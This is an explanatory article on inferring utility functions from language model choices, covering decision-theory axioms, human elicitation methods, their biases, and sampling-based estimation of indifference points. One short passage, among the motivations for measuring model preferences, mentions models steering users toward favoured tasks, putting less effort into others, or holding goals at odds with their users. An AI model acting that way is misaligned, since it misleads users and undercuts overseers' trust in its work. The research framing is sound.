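# Recovering stable utility functions from language model choices

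## What it means to recover a utility function from choices

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a chooser prefers whichever outcome has the higher number. These numbers can't be observed directly, so economists and psychologists infer them from choices. They offer someone two options and vary one until the person has no preference between them. Researchers now ask large language models the same kind of question. But a language model generates its answers partly at random and may choose differently when asked the same question again, so it is unclear whether any single set of numbers fits its answers.

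### Rankings and scales

To prefer one option to another is to find it more desirable, or more worth choosing. Preferences form a ranking when they are complete and transitive. They are complete if, for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a chooser who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. A utility function assigns numbers to options in a way that reproduces the preferences. For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. Infinitely many utility functions then represent the same preferences.

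Having many utility functions that fit the same ranking is a problem because they can imply different choices when outcomes are uncertain. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller ranks Amsterdam last, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff first. The utilities 0, 0.5 and 1 fit this ranking, and so do 0, 0.9 and 1. Suppose the traveller can choose between Bangkok and a lottery, which in decision theory means any option that yields various outcomes with stated probabilities. This lottery gives a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Its expected utility is the sum of the prizes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability, which is 0.75 on both scales. A traveller who values Bangkok at 0.5 should therefore take the lottery, while one who values it at 0.9 should go to Bangkok, even though both rank the cities the same way.

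Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, reversed this reasoning. An experimenter varies the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at three in four, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The result is a cardinal scale, on which ratios of differences have meaning. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok must be 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. Because the zero and unit are arbitrary, a utility of 4 for one model can't be compared with a utility of 4 for another without further assumptions.

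Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that expected utility can represent a chooser's preferences over lotteries if and only if they meet two conditions besides completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires that if one outcome ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as it. Independence requires that a component two lotteries share makes no difference to the preference between them. People often violate Independence. In a version of Maurice Allais's example, many prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. When the shared 66 per cent chance of $2,400 is removed from both options, many of the same people prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. No utility function makes both choices maximize expected utility. Failing to fit a utility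 function therefore does not by itself make a language model's choices any stranger than a person's.

### How a language model answers a two-option question

A language model produces text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) has a worked example with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the words "cat", "ball" and "car" have logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, which the softmax rule turns into probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The program then samples one word at random with those probabilities, so it usually writes "cat"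 and writes "car" about one time in ten.

The program divides all the logits by a number called the temperature before it applies the softmax rule. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "cat" rises to 0.86, which the paper rounds up to 0.90. At a temperature of 2, it falls to 0.50. Temperature changes how far the most probable token stands out, but never the order of the tokens. As the temperature approaches zero, the program almost always draws the token with the highest score, and a setting of zero conventionally means that it always takes that token.

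A two-option question puts this machinery to use as a measuring instrument. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ask a model to choose between a portfolio with an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and one with a return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. The model has to reply with the single token "A" or "B". This is a forced choice, since the prompt leaves no room for "equal" or "it depends". The choice probability of an option is the share of repeated, independent samples in which the model picks it, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, the log-odds, has a simple relation to the scores:

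log-odds of A over B = (logit of A − logit of B) ÷ temperature

Log-odds of zero mean that the model is indifferent between the two options. Economists have long used a formula of the same shape for human choices, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out. Buchanan and Foster prove that the match is exact, meaning that one can treat the model's choice as the maximum of a fixed utility plus a random term. Researchers can't observe the fixed part in people and have to estimate it statistically, but if a model's internals are open, they can read the logits after a single run. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google typically don't release the logits of their best models, so researchers have to ask those models the same question many times and count the answers. Either way, the scores are for the letters "A" and "B" rather than the portfolios, so any bias toward the letter A affects the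 measurement.

When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the logits for A and B depend on that reasoning, which is also sampled token by token. Suppose the reasoning favours A in seven samples out of ten and B in the other three, and the answer almost always follows the reasoning. The logits at the last step will show hardly any doubt in either case, although the choice probability of A is only about 0.7. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that a single chain of reasoning is inadequate evidence about such a model, because the model defines a distribution over many possible chains. The practical remedy is to sample repeatedly. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) draws many independent continuations from the same starting point at the same settings, reduces each one to its final answer, and counts the answers. Buchanan and Foster avoid the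 difficulty by testing only models that answer without reasoning first. They compare the resulting choices to the fast, associative judgement that psychologists call System 1. The comparison is fair, but testing only this kind of choice limits how far their results apply.

### Three senses of stability

The term "stable preferences" can refer to at least three properties, and a model may have one without the others.

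Repeatability means that sampling the same prompt again gives the same estimate, within sampling error. Coherence means that answers to different questions fit one utility function. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, test coherence by asking about money in two ways. If a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $300 for one flight and $240 for another, it should answer $60 when asked directly what price difference would make the traveller indifferent between the two. Invariance means that the estimate stays the same when irrelevant features of the prompt change, such as which option comes first.

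A hypothetical model chooses between a mug and a sum of cash. Without order effects, its log-odds of taking the cash would be zero at $20 and rise by 0.1 with each extra dollar. But whichever option comes first in the prompt gets a bonus of 1 in log-odds, so the model is indifferent at $10 when the cash comes first and at $30 when the mug does. A researcher who always puts the cash first would find about $10 every time, and would not discover that swapping the order triples the mug's price. A larger sample would only make the $10 estimate more precise. Ford and colleagues also separate persistent effects from noise when they measure coherence. They split each answer into the part explained by the best-fitting utility function, a persistent discrepancy, and random noise, and repeated calls reduce only the noise.

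Real measurements can also be consistent across repeated questions but vary with wording. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports how eight models chose between films. At temperature 0, their average consistency on repeated questions lay between 0.959 and 1.000, which is unsurprising because that setting removes the random draw. Across differently worded questions about which film is better, the rankings of the four largest models correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. The correlation dropped to roughly 0.3 when the prompt asked for a recommendation to a general audience. It is debatable whether that drop counts against invariance, since a film critic with stable preferences may love one film and recommend another to strangers. Testing invariance requires first deciding which features of a prompt are irrelevant, and that decision is much harder for wording than for the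 order of two options.

A model's choices can also change because its expectations change. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the value of an outcome from the value of an action that may lead to it. In a game of several rounds, the value of an action depends on what the partner will do next. If a new prompt changes the model's assumptions about the partner, the model may act differently even though it still ranks the outcomes the same way.

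### Why researchers want the measurement

One reason is that people have begun to hand decisions over to language models. Buchanan and Foster point to models that negotiate for a client, process the information behind lending decisions, and advise households on saving. The client cannot specify in advance what she would want in every case, so the model's own default fills the gaps in her instructions. If the default is cautious, she gets a cautious portfolio whether or not she is a cautious person. If the default is inconsistent, she may lose money. An agent that prefers A to C, C to B and B to A will pay a small sum to exchange C for A, then accept B in place of A and C in place of B. It then holds what it started with and has less cash. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and anyone who trades with the agent can exploit it.

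Ford and colleagues study a slightly different setup, in which software queries a model about what a particular customer would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, fits a utility function to the answers, and then picks an option for the customer. The utilities are supposed to be the customer's, not the model's. Coherence still matters, because contradictory answers cannot all be right about the customer, but a coherence test cannot reveal whether consistent answers are wrong.

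Other researchers want to know what the models themselves value. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, give three reasons. A model that favours some tasks may steer users towards them or put less effort into the rest. Its preferences may conflict with those of the people it works for. Preferences may also be relevant to whether an AI system has welfare that people ought to consider, or could be a trading partner. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, see fitted utilities as a way to detect unintended goals before more capable systems act on them.

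### Summarising choices and having values

All of this work supports one of two claims. The weak claim is that a utility function summarises a model's choices and so predicts which of two outcomes the model will pick. The strong claim is that the model has values and that the function describes them. Mazeika and colleagues make the strong claim, concluding from the coherence of the choices that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

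Philosophers found a gap in the inference long before anyone tried it on a language model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that someone whose preferences obey the axioms can be represented as having a utility function without actually having one. For example, a simple program that always picks the film with the higher review score has complete and transitive preferences. A utility function describes its choices without error, but nobody would think the program cares about films.

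Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this gap in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as lives saved in various countries. The fitted utilities predicted choices left out of the fit with an average accuracy of 0.944, which is strong evidence for the weak claim. Zhou and Ackerman then had the same models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, and told them that a win would fund either an outcome they ranked high or one they ranked low. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, with a confidence interval that includes 50 per cent. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8 per cent of its comparisons, so the models could do better work and the judges could see it. The null result shows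 that a coherent ranking is a poor guide to what a model will work harder for. It does not show that the models have no values, since a conscientious human translator does not translate better for her favourite charity either.

How much more the strong claim requires depends on what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, while the "revealed preference" tradition in economics identifies it with the choices or the disposition to make them. Wang and colleagues follow the economists and define preferences as stable dispositions to choose, so they don't have to address consciousness. That definition considerably narrows the gap between the weak and strong claims, but it still requires the disposition to be stable, and a model whose disposition flips with the order of the options does not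 obviously have the preference at all. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a similar range of theories of desire. Language agents, which are programs that add plans and memories written in English to a language model, would have desires under some theories that define desire by its role in everyday psychology, but might not under theories that require the inner workings of a human mind.

Evidence from a model's internal activity may help where collecting more choices cannot. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used probes, simple predictors that take this activity as input, and found that the activity carries information about how the model values its options. A probe trained while the model played its usual assistant character also predicted, better than a simple baseline, what the model chose when a prompt gave it a different character. This evidence is closer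 to what the strong claim requires, because it concerns whatever produces the choices. It also complicates the claim, because the characters do not all choose alike. Anyone who says that the model has values must therefore say whether they belong to the model or to the character.

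## How decision experiments find an indifference point

Economists and psychologists have developed several ways to find a person's indifference point, the sum of money or the probability at which the person has no preference between two options. All of them require assumptions to infer a utility from that point, and some of those assumptions fail even for people.

### Varying the sure sum or the probability

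In the certainty-equivalent method, the experimenter fixes a gamble and varies a sure sum. A gamble here means an option with two possible prizes, and an even gamble gives each prize a probability of one half. Suppose a subject chooses between an even gamble on $0 or $100 and a sure sum. She prefers the gamble to $30 but prefers $50 to the gamble. At $40 she has no preference, so $40 is the gamble's certainty equivalent. If she maximizes expected utility, then

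u($40) = ½ × u($0) + ½ × u($100)

Since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, let u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. The utility of $40 is then 0.5. To find the sum with a utility of 0.8, the experimenter offers an 80 per cent chance of $100 and again varies the sure sum.

In the probability-equivalent method, also known as the standard gamble, the experimenter instead varies the chance of the better prize, as in the traveller's lottery on Cardiff and Amsterdam. The certainty-equivalent method needs outcomes that can be varied in small steps, but a friendship or a disability can't be adjusted that finely. The probability-equivalent method needs only probabilities that can be varied in small steps, which Wakker and Deneffe (1996) consider more convenient in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*.

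*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) used standard gambles with 300 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read descriptions of five lives. The best had a loved job, close family and almost daily sport, and the worst had illness, money trouble and constant loneliness. They then chose between a guaranteed life situation and a medical gamble that could lead to a better life, a worse one or, in some cases, death. Most had concave utility curves, so each step up in life satisfaction added less utility than the one before.

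### Chaining answers into a scale

Each answer gives one point on the scale. To get more, the experimenter can use the first answer as a prize in later gambles, a method called chaining. The subject has valued the even gamble on $0 or $100 at $40. She then values an even gamble on $0 or $40 at $15, so the utility of $15 is halfway between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25. She values an even gamble on $40 or $100 at $66, which gives $66 a utility of 0.75. The three answers and the two endpoints make a five-point scale, on which the first $15 adds as much utility as the last $34.

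A fourth question tests this scale by asking how much an even gamble on $15 or $66 is worth to the subject. The gamble's expected utility is (0.25 + 0.75) ÷ 2 = 0.5, so she should say $40, as she did in the first question. Wakker and Deneffe note that the two answers must match for anyone who perfectly maximizes expected utility, but may differ for others.

Suppose she mistakenly answers $50 to the first question, then answers every later question according to her true preferences. The table shows the results if her utility rises in a straight line between the five points above.

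| Even gamble on | Answer without the slip | Answer after the slip | Utility the experimenter assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 or $100 | $40 | $50 | 0.5 |
| $0 or the first answer | $15 | $20 | 0.25 |
| the first answer or $100 | $66 | $73 | 0.75 |
| the second or the third answer (the check) | $40 | $45 | 0.5, if the scale is right |

Her last three answers are right for the questions she faced, but all three utilities between the endpoints are now assigned to the wrong sums. The check reveals an error, because she answers $45 where the scale implies $50. But the gap is only half as large as the original slip, and a mistake in the second or third answer would also have produced one, so the experimenter can't tell which question to ask again.

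McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, object to chaining because any bias in one response carries over to the next and can grow. An experimenter can avoid chaining by comparing every sum with a gamble on $0 or $100 and changing only the probability. But McCord and de Neufville also point out that the conventional methods give utilities that depend on the probabilities in the gambles. Singpurwalla (2009), in *The Utility of Reliability and Survival*, adds that when utilities are measured against the two endpoints, a better outcome can get a lower utility than a worse one. He suggests measuring each outcome against its neighbours on the scale, which keeps the utilities in the right order but reintroduces chaining.

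### Distorted probabilities and the trade-off method

A chained scale can fail its check even when the subject makes no random errors, because people don't always weight probabilities at their stated values. Suppose the subject treats an even chance of the better prize as a 40 per cent chance. Her certainty equivalent for the gamble on $0 or $100 then has a true utility of 0.4, although the experimenter records 0.5. Her next two answers have true utilities of 0.16 and 0.64. She values the check gamble at 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.352, so she names a smaller sum than she did at first. Averaging over many answers would not close this gap, because it isn't random.

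Wakker and Deneffe designed the trade-off method so that the weight a subject gives to a probability cancels out. In one of their experiments, subjects imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and had to choose an operation immediately. The common operation gives five more years of life to a patient with disease 1 and six to a patient with disease 2. The new operation gives only two years with disease 1, but Y years with disease 2. The subject states the Y that would make her indifferent. Suppose she answers 11. The experimenter replaces the six years with 11 and asks again, and she answers 17. If *p* is the weight she gives to having disease 2, the two answers imply

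*p* × [u(11) − u(6)] = (1 − *p*) × [u(5) − u(2)]

*p* × [u(17) − u(11)] = (1 − *p*) × [u(5) − u(2)]

The right-hand sides are identical, so going from 6 to 11 years adds as much utility as going from 11 to 17. The experimenter doesn't need to know *p*, as long as it is positive and stays the same across questions, so phrases such as "probably" can replace numerical probabilities. The method also works under some theories in which a prize's weight depends on whether it is the better or worse one, provided the two reference outcomes (here two and five years) both lie outside the range the experimenter is measuring.

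This robustness requires a longer chain of questions, and each question is harder because the subject has to compare two gambles instead of a gamble and a sure thing. If the errors in the answers are independent and equally large on average, Wakker and Deneffe expect the error in the ninth value to be three times the error in the first. The experimenter also can't fix the top of the scale in advance. Four subjects had to be left out of the analysis because no lifespan was long enough to make them indifferent in the last question. Another 16 of 81 subjects across two experiments appear to have taken a shortcut and added the same amount every time, which produces a straight utility curve even if their actual utility is curved.

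### Different methods give people different utilities

Wakker and Deneffe used all three methods on the same people. In the experiment on lifespans, they kept the answers of 41 subjects, 20 of whom also answered the probability questions. They assigned a utility of 0 to six years and a utility of 1 to the fourth trade-off answer, which averaged 31.5 years. For someone who maximizes expected utility, the second and third columns below would match, and so would the first and last.

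| Utility on the trade-off scale | Trade-off answer (years) | Certainty equivalent (years) | Probability equivalent of the trade-off answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 11.3 | 10.1 | 0.535 |
| 0.50 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 0.698 |
| 0.75 | 23.1 | 21.4 | 0.875 |

The probability equivalents were higher than the trade-off scale implies. On that scale, the first value should be worth a 25 per cent chance of the longest life, but subjects on average demanded 53.5 per cent before they would give up the certain outcome. In a similar experiment about money, the trade-off answers and certainty equivalents did not differ significantly, but the probability equivalents were again too high, at 35.8 per cent instead of 25 per cent for the first value. Wakker and Deneffe suggest this happens because people overvalue certainty, which affects both older methods, and because they pay more attention to whichever quantity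 they have to state, which makes the risk more prominent when that quantity is a probability. Every subject did the trade-off questions first and the probability questions last, so fatigue or practice could explain some of the difference.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, had already used the answer from one of the two older methods to set the question for the other. For example, a subject who values an even gamble on $0 or $100 at $40 is later asked what probability of $100 would make the gamble as good as a sure $40. A consistent subject must answer 50 per cent, even if she distorts probabilities, as long as she distorts them in the same way both times. Hershey and Schoemaker ran four such experiments, with gains and losses and with the two questions in either order, and found serious inconsistencies in all of them.

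They first considered random error and showed that it can bias a whole utility function as it spreads through linked answers, but not in the pattern they had observed. They favour a different explanation, a shift in the reference point. When the sure $40 stays fixed and the probability varies, subjects may think of the $40 as already theirs. The gamble then looks like a chance to gain $60 or lose $40, and the possible loss makes people more cautious. If that is right, the two methods' results differ by more than noise, and more data from either method would not make them agree.

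### Price lists and the curves behind them

Wakker and Deneffe asked their subjects to write down the value at which their preference would switch. Many experimenters prefer to observe choices, and the simplest way is a multiple price list. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) describes a version in which the subject chooses on every row between the same gamble and a sure sum that rises down the list from almost nothing to the top prize. Her certainty equivalent lies between the last sum she refuses and the first she accepts.

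The best-known list, which Charles Holt and Susan Laury introduced in 2002, varies the probability instead. Goeree and García-Pola (2023) used it in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, with a "safe" lottery that pays $16 or $21 and a "risky" one that pays $1 or $38.50. On each row, the chance of the better prize is the same for both lotteries, and it rises from 10 per cent on the first row to 100 per cent on the tenth. At 40 per cent, the safe lottery pays $18 on average and the risky one $16. At 50 per cent, the averages are $18.50 and $19.75, so someone who cares only about the average chooses the safe lottery on the first four rows and the risky one from the fifth row on.

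Researchers usually turn the number of safe choices into a measure of risk aversion by assuming a family of curves with a single parameter, *r*:

u(x) = x^(1 − r) ÷ (1 − r)

If *r* is zero, the curve is a straight line, and higher values mean more caution. Six safe choices imply an *r* between 0.37 and 0.64. Goeree and García-Pola argue that this number depends more on the assumed curve than on the subject. The list has four prizes. Setting the utility of the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1 leaves the utilities of $16 and $21 unknown, and one switch point can't determine both.

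Two subjects can get the same range for *r* and still choose differently elsewhere. Suppose the first has utilities of 0.55 for $16 and 0.68 for $21, and the second has 0.58 and 0.62. Both prefer the safe lottery when the chance of the better prize is 60 per cent and the risky one when it is 70 per cent, so both make six safe choices and get the same range. But they differ when the choice is between a sure $21 and a lottery that also averages $21, with a two-in-nine chance of $38.50 and otherwise $16. The lottery's expected utility is 0.65 for the first subject, who takes the $21 because its utility is higher, at 0.68. For the second, the lottery's expected utility is 0.67 and the utility of $21 is only 0.62, so the second gambles. The second subject sees little difference between $16 and $21 and a large difference between either of them and the extremes. That preference is reasonable, but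 no curve in the family fits it.

In their experiment, 69 per cent of 72 subjects made five or more safe choices and would conventionally count as risk averse. The same people then chose between lotteries and more spread-out versions with the same average. Only 30 per cent of the resulting patterns fitted a concave utility curve, and the number of safe choices on the price list did not predict who produced them. This evidence is weaker than the algebra. Only two subjects gave the same pattern in all six sets of lotteries, as expected utility requires, and each subject answered each question once. If subjects answer inconsistently, even a truly cautious person's choices would be spread across all the patterns. The algebra does not depend on these results, and it applies to language models as much as to people. A switch point on this list restricts the utilities of the prizes to a range, and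 estimating a single risk parameter also requires specifying the shape of the utility curve.

### Searches that choose the next question

A price list in one-dollar steps from $1 to $99 needs 99 answers, while a bisection search needs seven to narrow the range to less than a dollar, because each answer halves the remaining range. The search starts with a choice between a sure $50 and the even gamble on $0 or $100. If the subject takes the $50, the certainty equivalent must be lower, and the next offer is $25. If she takes the gamble, the next offer is $75.

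The method works only if every answer is correct, because the search never returns to a range that it has ruled out. But *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (Davidson and Marschak, 1958) starts from the observation that people offered the same options again do not always make the same choice, even when all the relevant circumstances seem unchanged. A language model's choices can also vary when its answers are sampled.

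A chooser whose true certainty equivalent is $40 might take a sure $50 in 88 per cent of samples. In the other 12 per cent, the chooser takes the gamble, and the search moves to the range from $50 to $100 and can never offer less than $50 again. If the log-odds of taking the sure sum rise by 0.2 with each dollar, which fits the 88 per cent, the chooser then takes $75 in 99.9 per cent of samples, $62.50 in 98.9 per cent and $56.25 in 96 per cent. These correct choices move the search down towards $50, so it will most likely settle near there, at least $10 too high, with no sign of the error.

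Mistakes are more common near $40, where the choice is close, but they cause smaller errors in the estimate there. After four questions the search has narrowed to a range $6.25 wide, yet for this chooser that range contains $40 in only 35 per cent of searches. The width of the final range depends on how many questions the program asked, so a researcher who reads it as a margin of error will greatly overestimate how accurate the search is.

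A full price list is slower but leaves evidence of the problem. If the same chooser answers nine separate questions, with sure sums from $10 to $90 in steps of $10, about 15 per cent of the time the answers contain at least one reversal, such as accepting $30 and refusing $40. Experimenters sometimes prevent reversals by letting subjects switch only once, as Goeree and García-Pola did with the Holt and Laury list. This gives a single switch point but hides how uncertain the subject was.

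Titration is an adaptive search that can reverse direction. In *Simple learning models can illuminate biased results from choice titration experiments*, Steele-Feldman and Anderson (2013) analyse the form that the psychologist James Mazur introduced in 1984, which researchers have used widely to study how animals and people weigh rewards against delays. The subject chooses between a standard option, whose reward is fixed, and an adjusting option, whose reward changes. Each block of trials ends with two free choices. If the subject picks the adjusting option both times, the adjusting reward goes down a step. If the subject picks the standard option both times, the adjusting reward goes up a step, and if the subject picks each option once, it stays the same. The adjusting reward eventually drifts back and forth around some value, and the experimenter takes its average as the indifference point.

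Several studies found that titration gave biased results. Researchers generally blamed the subjects, who might, for instance, favour or avoid whichever option kept changing. Steele-Feldman and Anderson show that the procedure can produce bias even when the subject has none. Suppose the standard is 3 units of food and the subject chooses each option in proportion to its size. When the adjusting option is at 2 units, it goes up with probability 0.36 and down with probability 0.16. When it is at 4 units, it goes down with probability 0.33 and up with probability 0.18. The amount therefore tends to return to 3 faster from below than from above, so it spends more time above 3. With steps of one unit, their formulas give a long-run average of about 3.26 units for a subject who is indifferent at 3.

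The second cause is that a reward can't fall below zero but can rise without limit, so random drift has more room on the upper side. If a chooser's log-odds changed by the same amount with every extra unit, its choices would push the reward back toward the indifference point equally hard from both sides. That would remove the first cause but not the second. Running the experiment for longer doesn't help with either.

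### Paying people to answer honestly

Economists usually pay subjects according to their answers, so that a careless or dishonest answer costs them money. With a price list, they usually pick one row at random and carry out the subject's choice on it. The subject can't influence which rows appear, so her best plan is to choose what she prefers on each.

Echenique and Prasad explain that adaptive searches weaken this incentive. Suppose the experimenter raises the sure sum until the subject accepts it, then stops and carries out one of the choices at random. A subject whose true indifference point is $40 gains nothing by accepting at $40, because whichever choice is carried out, he receives something he values at $40. If he holds out until $60, he has some chance of receiving $60 and otherwise still gets the gamble, so he overstates his certainty equivalent. Echenique and Prasad show that,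 under fairly mild assumptions, the experimenter can recover the true value from the inflated answer. They also design a payment that depends only on the final decision and prevents this manipulation in a bisection search.

Experimenters can also ask for a price directly. Many still use the payment scheme named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, from their paper *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964). The subject owns a gamble and states the lowest price at which she would sell it. The experimenter then draws a price at random. If the draw is at least as high as her price, she sells the gamble for the amount drawn. Otherwise she plays the gamble.

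Her stated price never sets the amount she receives, so she has no reason to bargain. Suppose the gamble is worth $40 to her. If she asks for $50 and the draw is $45, she keeps the gamble when she would rather have the $45. If she asks for $30 and the draw is $35, she has to sell for $5 less than the gamble is worth to her. She therefore does best by stating her true price. But when every price from $0 to $100 is equally likely, overstating by $10 costs her an average of only 50 cents, so she has little reason to work out her price to the dollar.

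### What changes when the subject is a language model

None of these payment schemes works on a language model as it does on a person. A researcher can promise the model money in the prompt, but the model has nothing to spend it on, and the promise is just more text that may affect the answer. The argument for honest pricing also assumes that the subject wants the better prize, and the researcher is partly trying to find out whether a model's choices track outcomes in that way. A model has no obvious motive to hold out for higher offers, though it might imitate the strategic behaviour that economists describe if the prompt includes the payment rule and the model writes out its reasoning first. Unpaid answers are also fairly common in research on people. Wakker and Deneffe's subjects, for example, chose between imaginary operations and investments.

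Some of the consistency that experimenters observe in human subjects may come from memory. Subjects in the trade-off experiment could see their earlier answers on a separate sheet, and anyone who remembers saying $40 can repeat it when the check question comes. A model that gets each question in a fresh conversation has no record of its earlier answers and can't adjust new ones to match, so a passed check is better evidence that one utility function fits than it would be for a person. If the researcher keeps all the questions in one conversation, the earlier answers become part of the prompt, and the model may continue a pattern of numbers, much like the people who added the same amount at every step.

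The lack of memory also makes the analysis of titration more relevant to models than to animals. To get exact formulas, Steele-Feldman and Anderson assumed that a subject's choice depends only on the current rewards, not on those of earlier blocks. They call this assumption unrealistic for a learning animal, but it describes a model in a fresh conversation very well, so a researcher who titrates a language model should expect the bias.

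Most of these procedures ask each question only once, because people get tired and bored, and because a person who hears the same question twice is likely to repeat her first answer. A language model can answer the same question hundreds of times with no memory of its earlier answers, so the speed of a bisection search matters much less. A researcher can offer the model nine sure sums a hundred times each, in separate conversations, and record how often it takes each one. A curve fitted to the nine shares gives the sum at which the choice probability is one half, and no single answer can send the measurement into the wrong half of the range. Singpurwalla had proposed something similar for people. He objected that the conventional search makes no allowance for a subject who is unsure, and suggested asking for simple choices at a range of set probabilities, then estimating the probability at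 which the subject would choose the gamble half the time.

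## Estimating an indifference point from varying answers

When a chooser's answers vary, researchers define the indifference point as the offer at which the chooser takes each option half the time. They use frequencies because a researcher can't tell from one answer how close the choice was. The chooser in the bisection example, who values the gamble at $40, takes a sure $50 in most samples and the gamble in the rest.

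Mosteller and Nogee (1951), in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, used this definition in what Becker and colleagues call perhaps the first laboratory measurement of utility. They offered a subject the same bet several times and recorded how often he accepted. They relied on an assumption named after the psychologist Gustav Fechner. Under this assumption, someone who faces the same choice many times under identical conditions takes the action with the higher expected utility more than half the time, and if he is indifferent, he takes each action half the time.

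Asking a language model each question in a fresh conversation almost exactly meets the requirement of identical conditions, but an even split can still arise in more than one way. A model that answers with a single token may have log-odds of zero at $40, so that every sample is a toss-up. A model that reasons first may firmly conclude that the gamble is worth less than $40 in half its samples and more than $40 in the other half. Then $40 is the median of many valuations, and the model may never arrive at $40 itself. The definition gives both models the same indifference point, which is enough to predict their choices, but "the model values the gamble at $40" describes the reasoning model less well.

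### Fitting a curve to the shares

The usual way to find the even split is to fit a logistic curve to the answers:

probability of taking the sure sum = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(x − m) ÷ s))

Here x is the sum on offer, m is the indifference point and s is the spread, which measures how gradually the chooser switches. In log-odds, the formula becomes (x − m) ÷ s, which rises in a straight line as x increases. The $40 chooser has a spread of $5, so the log-odds rise by 0.2 with each dollar. This chooser takes the sure sum in 12 per cent of samples at $30, 50 per cent at $40 and 88 per cent at $50.

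Suppose a researcher who doesn't know these values collects 50 samples at $35 and 50 at $45. The chooser takes the sure sum 16 times at $35 and 38 times at $45. The log-odds are the logarithms of 16 ÷ 34 and 38 ÷ 12, or −0.75 and 1.15. A straight line through those two points crosses zero at $38.95, which is the estimate of m, and its slope implies a spread of about $5.20. With three or more offers, a line rarely passes through every point, so researchers use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the m and s that make the observed answers most probable. This method can also use offers at which every answer was the same, where the observed log-odds are infinite.

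Testing whether the logistic curve is the right shape takes more than two offers, since some logistic curve fits almost any pair of shares. With more offers, real answers don't always fit one. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between Pampers diapers, Huggies diapers and neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each. Pampers cost between 25 and 40 cents, and the model answered 1,000 times at each of the 16 prices. It almost always chose Pampers below 30 cents and did so about half the time at 34 cents. But Pampers' share rose slightly at 35 cents and again at 40 cents, possibly because round prices are more common in written text. A logistic demand curve can only fall as the price rises, so fitting one smooths over these bumps. Because the bump at 35 cents is so close to the even split, the actual share may cross one half more than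 once, but the fitted curve always gives exactly one indifference point.

### How many samples the estimate needs

The precision of the estimate follows from two quantities, the noise in each share and the steepness of the curve. At $35 the chooser takes the sure sum with probability 0.269. A share from 50 samples then has a standard error of √(0.269 × 0.731 ÷ 50), or 0.063. The curve rises by 0.039 per dollar at that point, so an error of 0.063 in the share moves the estimated curve sideways by about $1.60. The 50 samples at $45 give another reading with the same standard error. Averaging two independent readings divides the error by √2, which leaves about $1.13. In general, for offers equally far above and below the indifference point,

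standard error of m = s ÷ √(N × p × (1 − p))

where N is the total number of samples and p is the choice probability at either offer. With 100 samples the standard error is about $1.1, and a 95 per cent interval extends about $2.20 either way. With 20 samples the standard error is about $2.5 and the interval extends almost $5 either way.

The researcher doesn't need to know the spread in advance if the two offers are on opposite sides of the indifference point, because a wrong value pushes the two readings in opposite directions and the errors cancel. With both offers on the same side, such as 50 samples at $50 and 50 at $60, the line has to be extended back to the indifference point at $40, and the standard error grows to roughly $7. That figure is optimistic, because in 40 per cent of such experiments all 50 answers at $60 would be the same.

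Samples near the indifference point are the most useful, even though the answers there vary the most. The variance of an answer is p × (1 − p), which is largest at an even split. The slope of the curve is proportional to the same quantity, and precision depends on the square of the slope divided by the variance, so the steeper slope near the indifference point outweighs the extra noise.

| Sure sum | Share taking it | Information per sample, relative to $40 |
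|---|---|---|
| $40 | 50% | 100% |
| $35 or $45 | 27% or 73% | 79% |
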